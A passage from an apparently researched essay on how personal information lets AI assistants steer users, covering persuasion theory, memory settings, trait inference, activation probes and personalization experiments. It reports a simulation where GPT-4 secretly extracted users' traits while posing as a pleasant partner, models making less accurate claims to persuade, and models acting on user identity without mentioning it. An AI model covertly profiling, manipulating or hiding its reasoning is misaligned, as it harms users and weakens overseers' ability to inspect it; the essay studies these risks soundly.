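However, a 37-point loss is still large. If an informed persuader would succeed 30% of the time, a guarantee of losing no more than 37 points is worthless. Babichenko and colleagues also proved that knowing the ranking does not let the persuader guarantee any fixed fraction of the informed success rate. The 37-point limit also assumes a single ranking from worst to best. If the offer has two attributes and the listener prefers more of each, the worst-case loss can again approach 100 points, although a useful bound returns when the attributes vary independently. The accountant, like most people,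 would like both higher pay and a shorter trip to her parents. But people differ in how much pay would make up for three hours' distance, and the note about her father's illness helps an assistant estimate the amount for her.

*Persuasion with Ambiguous Receiver Preferences* (Sapiro-Gheiler, 2023) studies a persuader who knows only the average and range of what listeners require to be persuaded. For example, a politician must decide how to disclose information about a welfare programme without knowing how demanding each voter is. The worst case for this persuader is harsher than what an assistant that knows nothing about its user faces, because the assistant still has general knowledge of people.

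Suppose the programme is equally likely to work or fail. Each voter approves if they think the chance that it works is above some threshold, and these thresholds average 40%. If the politician says nothing, every voter puts the chance at 50%. In the worst case, 80% of voters have a threshold just above 50% and the rest have a threshold of zero, so only 20% approve. The politician can instead choose messages that leave voters' belief equally likely to fall anywhere between 0% and 100%. A voter with a 70% threshold then approves 30% of the time, and one with a 10% threshold approves 90% of the time. The politician can therefore count on average approval of 60% however the thresholds are distributed, three times as much as by saying nothing, without knowing anything about any particular voter.

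### Small errors and honest answers

If a persuader loses a lot by knowing nothing about the listener, and a rough ranking recovers much of that loss, slightly blurring a detailed user model should achieve little. Gradwohl, Hu and Smorodinsky (2026) proved in *Robustness of Persuasion to Receiver Preferences* that, in nearly all versions of the Bayesian persuasion model with finitely many conditions and options, the persuader loses very little from sufficiently small errors about the listener's preferences. In the courtroom example, a prosecutor who knows only that the judge's standard is between 49% and 51% can aim for 51% and get nearly 59 convictions instead of 60.

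The exceptions arise when the persuader's plan depends on an option that the listener would choose only when certain, or only when exactly indifferent between other options. Gradwohl and colleagues give the example of a job candidate who is equally likely to be qualified or unqualified. A recruiter can reject her, offer a short contract or offer a long one, and she values the short contract a tenth as much as the long one. Even when he is certain that she is qualified, he is almost indifferent between the two contracts. If he slightly prefers the long one, she can get it half the time by revealing the truth about herself. If he slightly prefers the short one, nothing she reveals will get her the long one. They warn that such cases, though mathematically rare, may be common in practice, because many officials approve a request outright only when they are certain. They also found no single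 level of error that is harmless in every case.

Errors about framing can matter more. *Information Design with Large Language Models* (Dütting, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) adds framing to the model of persuasion by letting the persuader change the listener's beliefs before she sees any evidence. A language model predicts the belief that each framing will produce.

In one courtroom example, the investigation stays the same throughout and flags every guilty defendant and half of the innocent ones. (The paper's wording swaps the two groups, but its figures fit this version.) If the judge starts out believing that 33% of defendants are guilty, a flag raises her belief in a defendant's guilt to just under 50%, and she acquits everyone. If the prosecutor's style of argument moves her starting belief from 33% to one third, she convicts every flagged defendant, about two thirds of the total. A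 tiny error in predicting how his style will affect her could therefore leave him with no convictions.

This fragility disappears when the persuader can design the evidence as well as the framing, because he can then leave a small margin for error. Dütting and colleagues proved that, in this case, his loss grows at most in proportion to the error in his predictions, as long as the error is small. An assistant is closer to this case because it usually chooses both which facts to mention and how to word them. Removing a few details from the accountant's profile would therefore probably not reduce the assistant's steering power much.

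It also matters how the persuader gets his information. *Persuasion of a privately informed receiver* (Kolotilin, Mylovanov and colleagues, 2017) compares two persuaders. One asks the listener about herself and tailors what he discloses to her reply, while the other discloses the same information to every listener. When the listener chooses between two actions and preferences have a simple linear form, tailoring to her reply achieves nothing that a single untailored disclosure cannot. *Persuading an inattentive and privately informed receiver* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion for a listener who also decides how much attention to pay. But the supplement to the 2017 paper shows that tailoring can achieve more when there are more than two actions.

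The listener in these models has some protection because she can choose her reply. If one answer would get her less useful information, she can give another. An assistant that reads a stored profile, or infers what a user is like from her prose, does not need her reply, so she lacks this protection. This is a reason to prefer an assistant that asks the accountant how much she minds the distance over one that looks it up, at least if she understands how it will use her answer.

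### Learning from a person's choices

An assistant that starts out knowing nothing about its user may soon learn by watching what the user does. *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (Pan, Tambe and colleagues, 2026) studies a persuader who deals with the same listener many times. The listener gives new evidence less weight than she should. The persuader does not know how much less, and he can observe only her choices.

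One of their examples is an online marketplace that warns merchants about possible fraud. Suppose a merchant thinks an order has a 25% chance of being fraudulent and will hold it if the chance seems at least 60%. A merchant who gives evidence its full weight will hold the order after a warning that justifies a belief of 60%. A merchant who moves only 70% of the way from her old belief to the justified one will need a warning that justifies 75%. The marketplace wants merchants to hold as many orders as possible, so it would like to use the weakest warning that still works.

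To find this point, Pan and colleagues have the persuader start with evidence strong enough to be safe and weaken it step by step until the listener refuses, which shows that her true requirement lies between the last two messages. The persuader then returns to the safe side and repeats the process with much finer steps, squaring the step size each time (1/2, 1/4, 1/16, 1/256). The persuader could instead repeatedly halve the range of possibilities, but guesses at the midpoint often fail, and each failure loses the whole opportunity. A message with more evidence than necessary still works and loses only a little.

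The persuader's total loss, compared with someone who knew the listener from the start, grows only as the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of rounds. Going from a thousand rounds to a million increases this double logarithm by about a third. Pan and colleagues proved that no method can make the loss grow more slowly. The same approach works with more than two choices if the persuader knows the listener's preferences.

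This suggests that limiting an assistant's memory might help its user. An assistant that forgets each conversation has to start again with cautious messages, which, like the unsure prosecutor's, give the listener more information than she would otherwise get. Someone who has many short conversations would benefit more than someone who has a single long one. Real assistants would probably learn more slowly than the persuader in the model, who already knows what the listener wants and has only one number to discover.

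### When a platform knows what will look good

The listeners discussed so far understand what the persuader is doing. *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when a platform learns something about its users' reactions without the users realizing it. The model is about online shopping, and an earlier working paper, *A Model of Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2023), gives the details.

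A platform sells several products, each of high or low quality, and offers a user one at a time. She cannot see the quality directly. A low-quality product eventually produces bad news that reveals its quality, and a high-quality one never does. But some low-quality products are "glossy": something such as an attractive appearance or a hidden cost delays the bad news. The user knows that glossy products exist but not which ones they are. The longer she goes without bad news, the better she thinks the product is, and the more the platform can charge her.

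At first the platform doesn't know which products are glossy either. It offers the product she thinks is best, at the price she thinks it is worth, so on average she pays its actual value. Then the platform collects enough data to learn which products are glossy, and she doesn't realize that its offers now reflect this.

Suppose she thinks each of two products has a 50% chance of being good. A good product is worth a dollar to her and a bad one is worth nothing, so she will pay 50 cents for either. Suppose also that half of bad products are glossy and no good ones are. The platform learns that one of the two is glossy, and therefore bad. The other is not glossy, which raises its chance of being good to two thirds. She will pay 50 cents for whichever one the platform offers her, but the glossy one is worthless and the other is worth 67 cents on average.

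Which product the platform offers depends on how long the gloss lasts. If it wears off quickly, she will soon discover the glossy product is bad and stop paying for it, so the platform does better by steering her away from it. If the gloss lasts, the glossy product is the safer source of income, because the other product still has a one in three chance of being bad and has no gloss to hide it. Acemoglu and colleagues proved that the platform gains from its knowledge in both cases, while users gain if the gloss is sufficiently short-lived and lose if it is sufficiently long-lived.

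The Brookings Institution's summary of *A model of behavioral manipulation* equates short-lived gloss with users quickly discovering and correcting their mistakes. If the same holds for advice, an assistant's knowledge of what will appeal to its user is more dangerous in decisions where mistakes take longer to discover. Someone who asks for a restaurant finds out that evening whether the recommendation was good. The accountant might need several years to find out whether she should have moved, and she will never see what would have happened if she had stayed.

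Adding another product lowers the user's welfare when gloss lasts, there are already enough products, and she has similar expectations of all of them, because the platform becomes more likely to have a glossy one to offer. An assistant that can write any number of answers has a very large supply of framings, some of which may make its advice sound better than it is.

The harm depends on the user not realizing what the platform knows. If she did, she could treat any offer other than the product she already thought best as a sign of manipulation, and Acemoglu and colleagues note that the platform could then no longer use its knowledge. She would also lose the help she gets when gloss is short-lived. Acemoglu and colleagues think telling users about manipulation may sometimes be useful, but doubt it would change users' behaviour much.

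The platform in this model does not need the user's own history. It learns which products will appeal to her from the purchases, page visits and reviews of people with similar characteristics. It also doesn't need to know which products are good for her, beyond what it can infer from their gloss. An assistant could likewise learn from many other conversations which answers people with ailing parents tend to accept, if its developers collected that information and used it to improve the assistant. Deleting the accountant's own file would then protect her only to the extent that it kept the assistant from telling whom she resembled.

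## Where limits can be placed: memory, profiles and inference during a conversation

An assistant can use a fact about its user in an answer only if the fact is in its input or can be inferred from it. In January, while asking the assistant how to move a deadline, the accountant mentioned that her father was ill. In autumn, she asks it about the job. Between the two conversations, the company that runs the assistant has several chances to stop the fact from reaching the answer.

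### From disclosure to answer

The company could let the assistant use what she said about her father to help with the deadline, then store nothing when the conversation ended. In later conversations, the assistant would know nothing from this one unless she repeated it. But people often share personal information with assistants. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, found it in 34.5% of the 1.24 million messages that ChatGPT users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan donated to them. A question about moving three hours from one's parents encourages people to share more.

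A company that does keep the fact can delete it after a fixed time. This works well for circumstances that change, such as an illness, but badly for lasting traits, because the assistant soon learns those again. When Zaman and Garimella had a language model infer users' gender and country from their messages, the first 5% of each history already contained most of the signal. For someone who sends 1,000 messages a year, 5% of a year's history is 50 messages, sent in under three weeks. The company also has to delete every copy. If the software has turned the January conversation into a profile entry such as "puts family first in career decisions", deleting the conversation leaves behind the part that best predicts her reaction.

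Separating memory by topic or project keeps notes from one area out of another, but only if facts stay within their topics, and they often don't. The accountant mentioned her father in a conversation about a work deadline, so a work-only memory would store the note and supply it when she asked about the job. If she had mentioned him while planning a family visit, the same system would have withheld it.

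A profile can also be made coarser, for example by recording that she has family responsibilities rather than that her father was ill last winter. How much this protects her depends on how people in the broader group react. In the earlier example of the job offers, 80% of people with an ailing parent mostly worried about moving away. Suppose half the broader group has an ailing parent, and the other half is evenly split between the two types. An assistant that has only the coarse entry can then guess a member's type correctly 65% of the time, just under the two thirds it needs for tailoring to beat an answer that suits everybody. However, several coarse facts together can be as revealing as one exact fact. For example, if three independent traits each apply to one person in ten, only one person in a thousand has all three.

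Gating leaves the notes in storage but limits which ones the assistant receives for each question. A common kind of gate converts the question and every note into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers, and passes on the few notes closest to the question. A stricter gate uses a second language model to check whether a good answer needs each note. A gate can also follow fixed rules, such as never passing on health information for a question about money.

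Any of these would keep the father's illness out of a question about spreadsheets. The job question is harder, because the illness matters to her decision and a relevance gate should therefore let the note through. Because it matters, the illness also helps predict how she will respond to an answer that opens with her parents. A relevance gate is therefore better at preventing stray uses of a fact than at preventing steering in decisions where the fact is relevant. A fixed rule can withhold the note for the job question too, but then the assistant can't remind her of something she might want to consider.

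The last point at which a limit can be placed is after the accountant has typed her question and before the assistant reads it. Suppose she writes that she is leaning toward the new job because she stayed too long in an old one, and asks whether she is right. A program could remove her name and opinion and pass on a neutral question about how to choose between the two jobs. This would also give the assistant less to agree with, which matters because memory and profiles can make assistants more sycophantic. Her circumstances would stay in the question, because the assistant needs them to give useful advice. The rewriting program has to read everything she wrote, so this limit works only if that program doesn't help choose the answer.

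### What the settings in products control

The main assistants offer some of these limits. In 2025 ChatGPT had one setting for saved memories, which are short notes about the user, and another for drawing on past conversations. Deleting a conversation did not delete a saved memory that came from it, so a user who wanted to remove a fact had to delete both. Google turned on Gemini's use of past conversations by default in August 2025. Anthropic gave Claude a separate memory for each project. All three assistants also had a temporary or incognito mode that kept a conversation from being used in later ones. The companies revise these settings often, so these examples show the kinds of control a product can offer but may not match the current menus.

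Turning memory off stops an assistant from carrying facts from one conversation to the next. The model still has the general knowledge in its weights and whatever the user says in the current conversation. Other parts of the product may also supply facts about her, such as instructions she wrote herself, which are often a separate setting. Temporary chats aren't necessarily deleted immediately. In 2025, OpenAI could keep them for up to 30 days and Google for up to 72 hours, although neither company's assistant drew on them later.

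Software that gives the model access to a computer can reveal more. In *User awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues examined the June 2026 version of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. If a user had logged in with an Anthropic account, the tool put her e-mail address into the model's input. It also accumulated facts about her in memory files, and a model could find her name in the settings of other programs or in personal files.

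For most people, an e-mail address reveals little beyond a name and perhaps an employer. For a public figure, it can also lead the model to draw on what it learned about them in training. Zhong and colleagues tested Claude with 280 user identities, 70 of them well-known people in AI, on tasks where the user's identity should not have mattered. The average effects were small. With the well-known AI figures, for example, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had just said it would. Some individuals had larger effects. Claude treated borderline requests as suspicious 7.3 percentage points less often when they came from Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, than when they came from members of the general public. In these tests, Claude also had a memory file giving the user's name and affiliation or job. But the well-known AI figures lowered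 Claude's confidence even when it had only an e-mail address, so turning memory off would probably not remove such effects.

### What a model can tell from the text

The largest gap in all these limits is what a model can infer during the conversation itself. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) showed how much a language model could infer from ordinary writing. In one example, a comment mentioned getting stuck at an intersection waiting for a "hook turn", and GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, concluded that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers make this manoeuvre.

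"Beyond Memorization" tested GPT-4 on 5,814 comments by 520 Reddit users, using hand-made labels for eight attributes, including age, income, location and relationship status. GPT-4's first guess matched 85.5% of the labels, and one of its first three guesses matched 95.2%. It did best on sex (97.8%) and worst on income (62.5%), with location at 86.2%. The labels were the judgements of human readers, who could search the web and see which part of Reddit a comment came from. The figures therefore measure how often GPT-4 agreed with careful human readers on attributes they felt fairly sure about, which may differ from how often it was right about the users.

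Staab and colleagues then ran the comments through a commercial tool that removed places, names, ages, dates, organizations and other identifying details. GPT-4's accuracy in inferring location fell from about 86% to about 55%. Accuracy fell from 85% to 44% for the attributes that human readers had found easiest to infer, but only from 69% to 62% for the few they had found hardest. The tool removed what people had stated directly but left most of what they had implied. A filter that strips personal details from the accountant's question would probably have the same weakness.

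An assistant can also learn about its user by asking questions. In a simulation, Staab and colleagues instructed one copy of GPT-4 to be a pleasant conversation partner while secretly working out its user's age, sex and place of residence. Other copies played the users and were told not to reveal these things. Over 224 conversations, the questioner was right 59% of the time. Limits on what an assistant stores don't restrict what it asks, so it could replace a deleted profile by asking a few harmless-looking questions.

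More recently, Zaman and Garimella studied the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people who had also reported information about themselves. They removed messages in which users described their own demographics, then had Llama-3.3-70B, an openly available model, guess users' demographics from the rest. They scored the guesses with F1, which combines the share of guesses that are right with the share of true cases identified, and has a maximum of 1. The model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket.

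These scores overstate how accurately the model guessed some users' traits. It misidentified half of the women as men and did not correctly identify anyone aged 45 or over. The overall gender score can still be high if most users are men, as 174 of the 212 people in one Indian subgroup were. The country score may partly reflect language, since someone who writes in Portuguese is probably Brazilian. It may also reflect place names, since the paper is inconsistent about whether they remained in the text. The model's explanations for its guesses relied on stereotypes. It associated technical subjects with men, and technical skill and fluent English with Western countries. As a result, it placed about half of the Pakistani users in the wrong country, often the United States or Britain.

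Stereotypes can also outweigh what users say. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) found in *Reading Between the Prompts* that, for several groups, models continued to act on stereotyped cues even after the user had explicitly identified with a different group. A wrong guess gives an assistant no power to steer the user, because it will choose the wrong framing, but it still changes the answer she gets. A stored profile that she can read and correct would at least let her fix the error.

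Models can also make inferences about more personal subjects. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) tested a model on conversations about mental health, some of them synthetic, and its first guesses were right for 76.5% of 2,166 inferred details. The model did better on demographic and economic details (80.4%) than on mental health itself (74.6%), even though people disclosed demographic and economic details less often. Knowing how often someone receives social or emotional support might help an assistant predict how they will take advice, but the model's first guess about this was right only 39.6% of the time, less often than its first guess about whether they were married.

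Personality probably matters more to framing than age or country. *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026) tested systems that adapted to a user's personality, either after being given the trait or by inferring it from the conversation. Based on ratings by two AI judges, inference alone achieved about 40% of the improvement that came from knowing the trait, and most of the improvement for extraverted and neurotic users. Withholding a profile would thus have made little difference for those users, or for introverted and emotionally stable users, to whom the systems barely adapted even when given the trait.

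European law requires some limits of this kind. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), companies may process only the personal data they need for a stated purpose, a principle called data minimisation. The regulation's definition of profiling includes automated predictions of a person's behaviour or preferences, and people have a right to object to profiling in many cases. Its strictest rule on automated decisions applies only when software alone makes a decision with legal or similarly serious effects, so it would rarely cover advice that a user is free to ignore. The regulation also exempts anonymous information, but the results of Zaman and Garimella suggest that conversations can remain revealing after a company has removed the obvious identifiers. Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned manipulating people, or exploiting vulnerabilities such as age or disability,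 in ways that distort their behaviour and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, mainly concerns telling users that they are talking to an AI and protecting them from self-harm. Neither the AI Act's ban nor the California law sets a general limit on what an assistant may remember.

### Reading and editing the model's picture of its user

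If an assistant can infer what the company has withheld, the company could also intervene inside the model. As a model reads a conversation, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. A probe, the simple classifier described earlier, predicts a user's traits from these numbers. It also identifies a direction in the activations along which the predicted trait changes. Shifting the activations slightly in that direction while the model is working can make it respond as if the user were older or richer.

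Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) built a dashboard on this principle. It sits beside the chat window, shows the probes' estimates of the user's traits as the conversation proceeds, and lets the user change them. A user might notice that the assistant takes her for a student and correct it. A later study by Chen, Wu and colleagues, *What Kind of User Are You?*, found similar directions in several openly available chatbots. But the display is only as accurate as the probes, and *How High Is 0.6?* showed that probes can score well just by picking up the wording of a conversation.

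One way to address that objection is to compare the reading with the model's behavior. *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organization Transluce, defines a model's belief about its user by the answers the model then gives. If someone asks what to wear to a friend's wedding and the model suggests a dress, it is treating the user as a woman. The researchers trained a second model, a decoder, to take the first model's activations and answer questions in plain language about the first model's beliefs.

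The decoder was tested on real conversations from the PRISM dataset, using a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. In 73% of cases it matched the gender implied by the model's own behaviour, and in 61% it matched the user's actual gender. Asking the model directly gave the right gender 56% of the time. With a larger Llama model, the decoder was right 47% of the time, while direct questions got the right answer at most 26% of the time, depending on their form. A company that checked its limits by asking the assistant what it knew about the user could therefore miss much of what the assistant had inferred.

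Probes can also miss a model's beliefs about its user if researchers train them on artificial examples. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* trained probes on prompts in which users stated their traits outright. The probes had F1 scores of 0.98 or 0.99 on similar prompts, but only around 0.4 on natural conversations, where the model had formed its belief from hints. A developer who relied on such a probe might conclude that a limit had worked when the model had inferred the trait from hints.

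The same work also tried to edit the model's inferences about its user. It compressed them into 128 numbers, from which a second copy of the model that had never seen the conversation could reproduce them. Changing these numbers in the Llama model flipped 78% of its answers about a targeted trait, compared with 21% for an ordinary edit of the same size and 13% for a random one. In one illustration, lowering a user's inferred income also shifted the model's travel advice toward cheaper options. But changing the numbers also flipped 37% of the answers about traits the researchers had not targeted, so an edit meant to hide the accountant's income might also change what the assistant infers about her age or education.

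*Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wu and Le, 2026) came closest to testing whether suppressing a trait removes the model's ability to act on it or only hides it. The researchers wrote pairs of conversations that were identical except that one contained hints of the user's race, gender or age, such as a cultural reference or a piece of slang. Each conversation ended with a request for five films. They used the difference in the model's activations between the two versions as a direction for the trait, and removed that direction while the model wrote its recommendations.

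The recommendations became less stereotyped. In one model, removing the direction for race at the strongest setting reduced the share of films associated with the hinted race by 13 percentage points when the conversation also hinted at age, and by 9 when it also hinted at gender. The edit usually worked better than an instruction to ignore demographics, which sometimes made the recommendations more stereotyped. Scores on a general knowledge exam fell by at most 2.8 points. But the edit rarely reduced only the content it targeted. Across 18 combinations of model and trait, the targeted content fell significantly in seven, and content associated with the other hinted trait stayed the same in only three of those.

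Yan and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell from their measurements whether the edit removed the model's information about the trait or only hid it. They looked at which films the model recommended, and did not check whether a probe could still recover the trait after the edit. The hints stay in the conversation, and the model rereads them for every word it writes, so it may be able to infer the trait again from other clues. It is also unclear how much of the effect involved a belief about the user. Someone who has been discussing playground games may get children's films because of the subject, whatever age the model infers.

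An edit can also change what a decoder reports without changing how the model behaves. When Choi and colleagues altered activations so that a decoder reading a single middle layer would report a different trait, the decoder's output changed but the model's behaviour often did not. Edits made using decoders that read every layer were much better at changing behaviour. A dashboard can therefore show that the assistant no longer classes its user as wealthy while its answers stay the same. In *Do LLMs change their minds about their users and know it*, by contrast, pushing a model's activations away from the user's true age made it less accurate both at reporting the age and at tasks that depended on it indirectly. The results seem to depend on where and how researchers intervene, so a company would have to test how each edit affects the assistant's answers.

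Training a model not to mention what it has inferred would be a poor substitute. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* warns that this may not remove the inference's influence and may make it harder to inspect. Zhong and colleagues observed something similar that no one had set out to cause. In their tests, Claude Opus 4.5 referred to the user's identity in 30% of its written reasoning. The latest Claude and GPT models did so in under 3%, but they still changed their behaviour according to who the user was.

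### Predicting what will persuade one person

Age, gender and income are only indirect evidence of how someone will react to a message. In *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles*, Park, Park and colleagues (2026) studied reactions directly, using ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite counterarguments and publicly mark the comments that changed their minds. They tried to predict which comments would succeed from the poster's earlier posts and comments across Reddit.

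Each author had an average of 784 earlier items, too many to use at once, so the system selected a few. One model read the new post and wrote a question about its author. For a post about health policy, the question might be whether the author cares more about individual freedom or the common good. A search program found the old items that best matched the question, a second model summarized them in a profile, and a third used the profile to predict whether a given comment would change the author's mind. Park and colleagues trained the first two models by rewarding searches and profiles that led to better predictions. This gating serves the opposite purpose, because it lets through whatever helps predict persuasion.

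With Llama-3.3-70B making the predictions, the history raised the F1 score from 0.33 to 0.47, but F1 depends partly on how readily a model predicts success. AUC, which avoids this problem, is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen successful comment above a randomly chosen unsuccessful one, so guessing would score 50%. The model's AUC was 65.4% without the history and 68.3% with it. The post and the comment alone therefore put it about 15 points above chance, and the author's whole Reddit history added about 3. A smaller Llama model gained 5 points from the history, and GPT-4o mini lost 1.

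A limit on memory would have removed the smaller part of what these models could predict. All three date from 2024, and current models may predict more from the same history and also from the post alone.

The quality of predictions depended heavily on the kind of profile. For two of the three models, general summaries of an author's history, written without the task in mind, led to worse predictions than no profile. Profiles of demographic traits also did worse than the trained ones, with an F1 of 0.38 against 0.47 when both used Llama-3.3-70B and the same search method. This limits the significance of the results on inference from text, because a model that correctly guesses a user's age and country has not learned much about which argument will persuade her. Removing demographic facts from a profile, which a privacy rule would probably target first, might also leave most of the profile's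 predictive value in place.

Park and colleagues compared the most and least useful old items for each post and found that the least useful were more often about the same topic as the post. Remarks on other subjects may show better how a person thinks. If so, separating memories by topic would withhold some of the most useful evidence for predicting persuasion, and would reduce steering power more than the accountant's case suggests. The finding is tentative. The three models' lists of the five most useful items had only one or two items in common on average, so the scores may partly be noise.

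Even accurate predictions on this task would not give an assistant the same degree of power to steer its user. A model can rank comments well by recognizing good arguments, which requires only general knowledge of people, or by recognizing authors who change their minds easily. Neither ability is enough to choose among several framings for the accountant. To do that, the assistant would have to predict how the same person would respond to different versions of the same advice, and ChangeMyView has no record of how an author would have reacted to a comment that no one wrote.

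## Whether an assistant with less personal information persuades less

Researchers measure how much personal information helps an AI persuade people by having the same AI try to persuade two randomly chosen groups and giving it facts about the people in only one. The results are mixed. In the largest set of experiments, personal information increased persuasion by less than half a point on a 100-point scale. In a recent experiment on ranking stocks, 59% of people changed their ranking when the AI had personal information about them, compared with 35% when it didn't. In another experiment, personal information made the AI less persuasive.

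In most of these experiments, the researchers told the AI what to argue for, so the results measure how much an assistant can steer people, not how much it does in ordinary use.

### Arguments about politics

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults. Participants rated their agreement with statements about a political issue from 0 to 100, discussed the issue with a language model that argued for one side, and then rated the statements again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The experiments covered 707 issues and 19 models, including some of the strongest available in May 2025. In the last experiment, four versions of leading models moved opinion by 8.6 to 11.8 points relative to the control group.

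Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of personalizing the arguments. The simplest added the participant's initial rating, and their written reasons for it, to the model's instructions. The second trained the model on earlier conversations, along with those participants' opinions, their reasons and nine other facts about them, such as age and party. In the third, the model drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and a second model, trained to predict changes of opinion, used all this information about the participant to pick the reply likely to persuade them most. This third method came closest to the informed assistant in the worked example about job offers.

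Personalization added 0.43 points on average, though the data were compatible with values from 0.22 to 0.64. No method added more than one point in any experiment. Models told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.34 points, so personalization would add about a twentieth to that.

Changes unrelated to the individual mattered more. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, the same size but trained differently after the initial stage, differed by 3.5 points. Using ten times as much computing power in initial training added about 1.6 points. Picking the most promising of several drafts added 2.3 points for openly available models, but only about 0.6 for leading commercial ones. Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that the commercial models' drafts were too similar for the choice to make much difference. If so, even an assistant that could predict a user's reactions perfectly would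 gain little unless its draft answers differed enough.

The most effective instruction, to provide facts and evidence, raised the persuasive effect from 8.34 to 10.60 points. To see why, Hackenburg and colleagues counted the checkable claims in about 91,000 conversations. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation with this instruction and fewer than 10 with the others. Across the eight strategies they tested, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. At that rate, all the personal information added about as much persuasion as one and a half more claims.

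Two techniques that depend more on the listener did worse than simply telling the model to persuade. One recasts the argument in terms of moral values, and the other, called deep canvassing, is a method of sympathetic conversation. An assistant can give the accountant 25 reasons to take the job without any notes on her. The reasons also don't have to be true, since the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. However, Hackenburg and colleagues varied the instructions rather than the number of claims, so something else about fact-filled answers may have persuaded people. The strength of the link between the number of claims and persuasion is also very uncertain, because they tested only eight strategies.

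These experiments probably understate what a model gains from knowing about a person, because the version without personal information soon learned about participants from the conversation. Conversations averaged seven turns, in which participants could explain what they thought and why. The 0.43 points measure what the extra information added to what the model learned this way. This is the right comparison for a limit on stored profiles, which does not change the conversation, but it does not show how persuasive a model would be if it learned nothing about the person.

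Researchers can easily overestimate the effect of personalization when every participant receives it. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) describes an example from Lin and colleagues (2025). In three experiments, chatbots tailored political arguments to participants' stated preferences, and personalization came out as the most effective strategy in a later analysis. Lin and colleagues then ran a fourth experiment in which one group received untailored arguments, and found no significant difference between the groups.

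*On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi et al., 2025) is widely cited for its finding that people had about 81% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent after a debate if the opponent was GPT-4 with access to their demographic details than if it was a human. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so an 81% increase turns a 50% chance into 64%. The figure combines the effect of the personal details with every other difference between GPT-4 and a human debater. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) nevertheless cites the study as evidence that personalized content persuades better than generic content. Testing that claim requires comparing GPT-4 with and without the details. Salvi and colleagues tested both versions, but the 81% figure does not compare them.

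### Choosing stocks and judging a flood budget

Personal information made a larger difference in an experiment reported in *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026). The researchers asked 240 Americans who had invested in stocks to rank three drug companies as long-term investments, using real data with the companies' names hidden. Participants then discussed their choice with GPT-5.4, a more recent OpenAI model, and ranked the companies again. The researchers had assigned the AI one of the six possible rankings, and it argued for that ranking as if it were its own judgment. No ranking was correct, because the companies suited different priorities.

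For half the participants, the AI had a profile with their age, gender, ethnicity, education, job, location, income, household and values. It had to tie every reply to at least one fact about the person's life. For example, it used their income and household to explain what was at stake in comparing two companies. For the other half, the AI had no profile. Both versions followed the same sequence of arguments and could cite only the evidence on the companies' information cards. The experiment therefore mainly tested the effect of framing the same evidence around a person's life.

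With the profile, 59.2% of participants changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% without it. On a scale where opposite rankings are four points apart, participants moved 1.48 points toward the AI's ranking with the profile and 0.98 without it, so the untailored AI moved them about two thirds as far. The profile increased the total change in rankings by 0.70 points but movement toward the AI's ranking by only 0.50, so some of the additional change was not toward the AI's ranking.

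Rahman and colleagues also tested whether matching a person's style makes an AI more persuasive, for instance by using exclamation marks and emojis with extraverts. More people changed their ranking when the AI did this (53.3% against 40.8%), but the difference was no longer significant after a correction for the number of outcomes tested. Participants who received the matched style moved no closer to the AI's ranking than other participants did.

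Participants noticed that the AI with the profile tailored its responses to them, and they felt more influenced by it (5.20 against 4.46 on a seven-point scale). They did not rate it as more correct, intelligent, trustworthy or likeable. A company that checked only whether users liked and trusted its assistant would have missed the effect on their choices, and would have done better to ask whether they felt influenced.

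It is less clear how much the profile changed people's views, because it had little effect on another measure. Participants also rated how likely they would be to invest in each company, and these ratings shifted toward the AI's favourite by almost the same amount with the profile (27.6 points on a scale that runs to 200) as without it (27.4 points). The profile therefore changed how people ranked the companies, but not detectably how willing they were to invest in them. This is possible if many people saw the companies as nearly tied, so that a slight push could reverse their order. Participants did not have to invest any money based on their answers.

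In every version, including the one without the profile, the AI knew how the participant had first ranked the companies and why. Even when it adapted neither its arguments nor its style, 26.7% of participants changed their ranking.

Yazan and colleagues tested the same model on a different kind of decision and found almost the opposite. Their 407 British participants read about a fictional city planning a flood barrier. Experts had recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. GPT-5.4 then argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, and participants answered again.

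The AI gave everyone the same arguments, which the researchers had written. In the tailored version, it told participants it would tailor its explanations, then used analogies and terms from their job, studies or hobbies. In some versions it was warm, with greetings, praise and emojis. The neutral, untailored version reduced confidence in the experts the most. Tailoring alone made the AI about 7 points less persuasive, and so did warmth alone, but an AI that was both warm and tailored was about as persuasive as the neutral, untailored one.

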